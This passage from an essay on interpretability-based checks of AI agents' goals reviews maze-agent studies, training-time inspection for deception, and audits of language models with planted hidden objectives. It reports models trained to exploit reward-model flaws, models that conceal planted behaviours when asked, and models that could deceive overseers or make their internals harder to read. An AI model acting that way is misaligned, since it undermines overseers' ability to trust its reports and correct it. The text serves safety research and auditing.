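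The evidence from mazes fits this picture better than it fits a single goal, though those agents are small and their task is narrow. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that, in an agent collecting several objects, strongly negative activations marked regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects there. The agent did not develop a specialised channel for each object, and a researcher who searched only for a "current goal" channel might have missed this pattern.

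An agent could also combine the two arrangements, with a general planner that receives its targets from many context-dependent influences. The Sokoban network shows that a network can contain reusable machinery for finding routes, but researchers don't know how it chooses which box to move next. To tell the arrangements apart, they could edit a supposed goal in many contexts. If the goal is separable, one edit should redirect the agent almost everywhere, and the agent should make new plans for the new target. If many influences share control, the edit's effect should vary with context, and old habits should remain.

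Developers might be able to train agents so that their goals are easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe gradient routing, a method that controls which weights can change when a model learns chosen concepts, so that the related computation forms in a known region of the network. Developers would still need to show that no other part of the network performs the same computation, and they can only route concepts they can identify in the training data.

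### Inspecting the agent before it could mislead its overseers

All these tests become harder if an agent is trying to pass them. In *A Transparency and Interpretability Tech Tree* (2022), Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who first wrote up Olah's curve, argued for understanding the training process as well as the finished model. A model that already intends to deceive its overseers might make its internals harder to interpret, but a version from before it formed that intention would have no reason to. If researchers could recognise the conditions that lead to deception, they might stop it from developing instead of having to outwit a deceptive model.

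Studying training can also answer causal questions that studying a finished model can't. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the models became much better at learning from context. To test the connection, the researchers built part of the mechanism into the network's architecture. With this change, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models improved earlier than they had without it. Deleting the heads from a finished model would have shown only that the model used them, not that their formation caused the improvement.

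One objection to Hubinger's proposal is that nobody has an established list of warning signs for deception. Researchers found most known precursors of other changes only after they knew what to look for. Small models trained to deceive could provide candidate signs, but those signs might not appear when deception develops in another way.

A dangerous change could also happen between two checkpoints. It is somewhat encouraging that an abrupt change in behaviour can come from gradual internal changes. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became more like induction heads and together produced a sharp transition. Researchers who measured the individual heads would have had more time to notice the change. But this doesn't show that every important change is gradual.

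Language models pose a further difficulty because they learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already know a lot about deception and about how people test AI systems. Researchers would therefore have to start inspecting during that earlier training, or distinguish a model that knows about deception from one that tends to deceive. Results from one run may also not apply to another. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of random seeds in which most runs developed similarly but some differed substantially, so finding no problems throughout one run is limited evidence about the next.

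### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can test their methods on a model whose objective they chose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about supposed flaws in the reward models that developers use to imitate human ratings, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

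Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the result doesn't show how much the internal readings contributed.

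Automated auditors have been less successful. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigated the same model by questioning it and examining its internal features. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test of 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and don't reveal it when asked. Its automated investigator did best with tools that only query the model, although some tools that use the model's internals also helped. Some tools that found useful evidence when tested alone did not make the investigator more successful, so part of the difficulty is using the evidence. Models that learned the planted behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

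When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can check whether an audit identified it correctly. They can rarely do this for an objective that a model developed by itself. But planted objectives may be easier to find than others, because the special training can leave traces. If every model in a test has a planted objective, the test also can't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in an ordinary model. A better test of value verification would include models with no planted objective and models whose objectives arose from reinforcement learning, and would give matched teams of auditors different access to weights and data.

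### Acting on readings during training

A reading can also help developers change an agent before training ends. Barez and colleagues' loop is meant for this. Developers first set limits for a quantity, then monitor it, intervene if it crosses a limit, and test again.

Developers could test the maze-solving mouse on a fixed set of mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They might let the mouse go to the corner in at most 5% of the mazes, and also measure how strongly its cheese channels influence its moves. If it exceeded that limit, they could return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training with more varied cheese positions. They would then need new mazes for the final test. Setting the limit in advance stops developers from excusing a bad result.

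No published system carries out the whole loop at scale, but researchers have demonstrated individual steps. Steering a model along the persona vector for a trait while it trains can limit how much of the trait it acquires. In another experiment, researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. But deleting some personal information from training data can make a model memorise more of what remains, so the re-evaluation after an intervention has to cover more than the original problem.

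The hardest step in monitoring an agent's values may be choosing what to measure, because no internal quantity has passed all the tests needed to support a claim about a goal. Any training that directly or indirectly rewards an acceptable reading can also make that reading less informative.

### One source of evidence or a guarantee

A modest argument for internal readings is that they can catch problems that other methods miss. Suppose 10% of unacceptable agents pass the behavioural tests and 20% pass an internal check. If passing one is independent of passing the other, only 2% pass both. If the same agents tend to pass both, the figure could be as high as 10%, at which point the internal check would add nothing. Its value therefore depends on how often it catches unacceptable agents that the behavioural tests miss, which researchers could measure by trying both methods on agents with planted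 objectives.

On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be complete. A developer could combine behavioural tests, training records and internal readings, and delay a release when the results conflict. The commenter who doubted Wentworth's proposal made a related argument for methods that still work with weak tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, even a small piece of internal evidence could help one expose the other's plan, whereas retargeting a search requires first finding the search and the right concept.

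Several imperfect checks may not be enough, because they can share a blind spot. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust to a model that deceives its overseers, and that a partial explanation of its internals can create false confidence. More tests of the same kind don't solve this. In the open grid, a tester can check every state, so a guarantee is possible without explaining the network. No one can do that for a language model working on long tasks, so a comparable guarantee would need an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding a network.

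Current explanations are far from that standard even for small agents, so a developer who must decide soon has only the modest approach. Partial results from the more ambitious research can still improve the checks that developers use in the meantime. A guarantee would also have to state which behaviour is acceptable and in which situations. Brown and colleagues' tests start from a human reward function or a set of human preferences, and if those are wrong, an agent can pass every test and still do something its users would reject.
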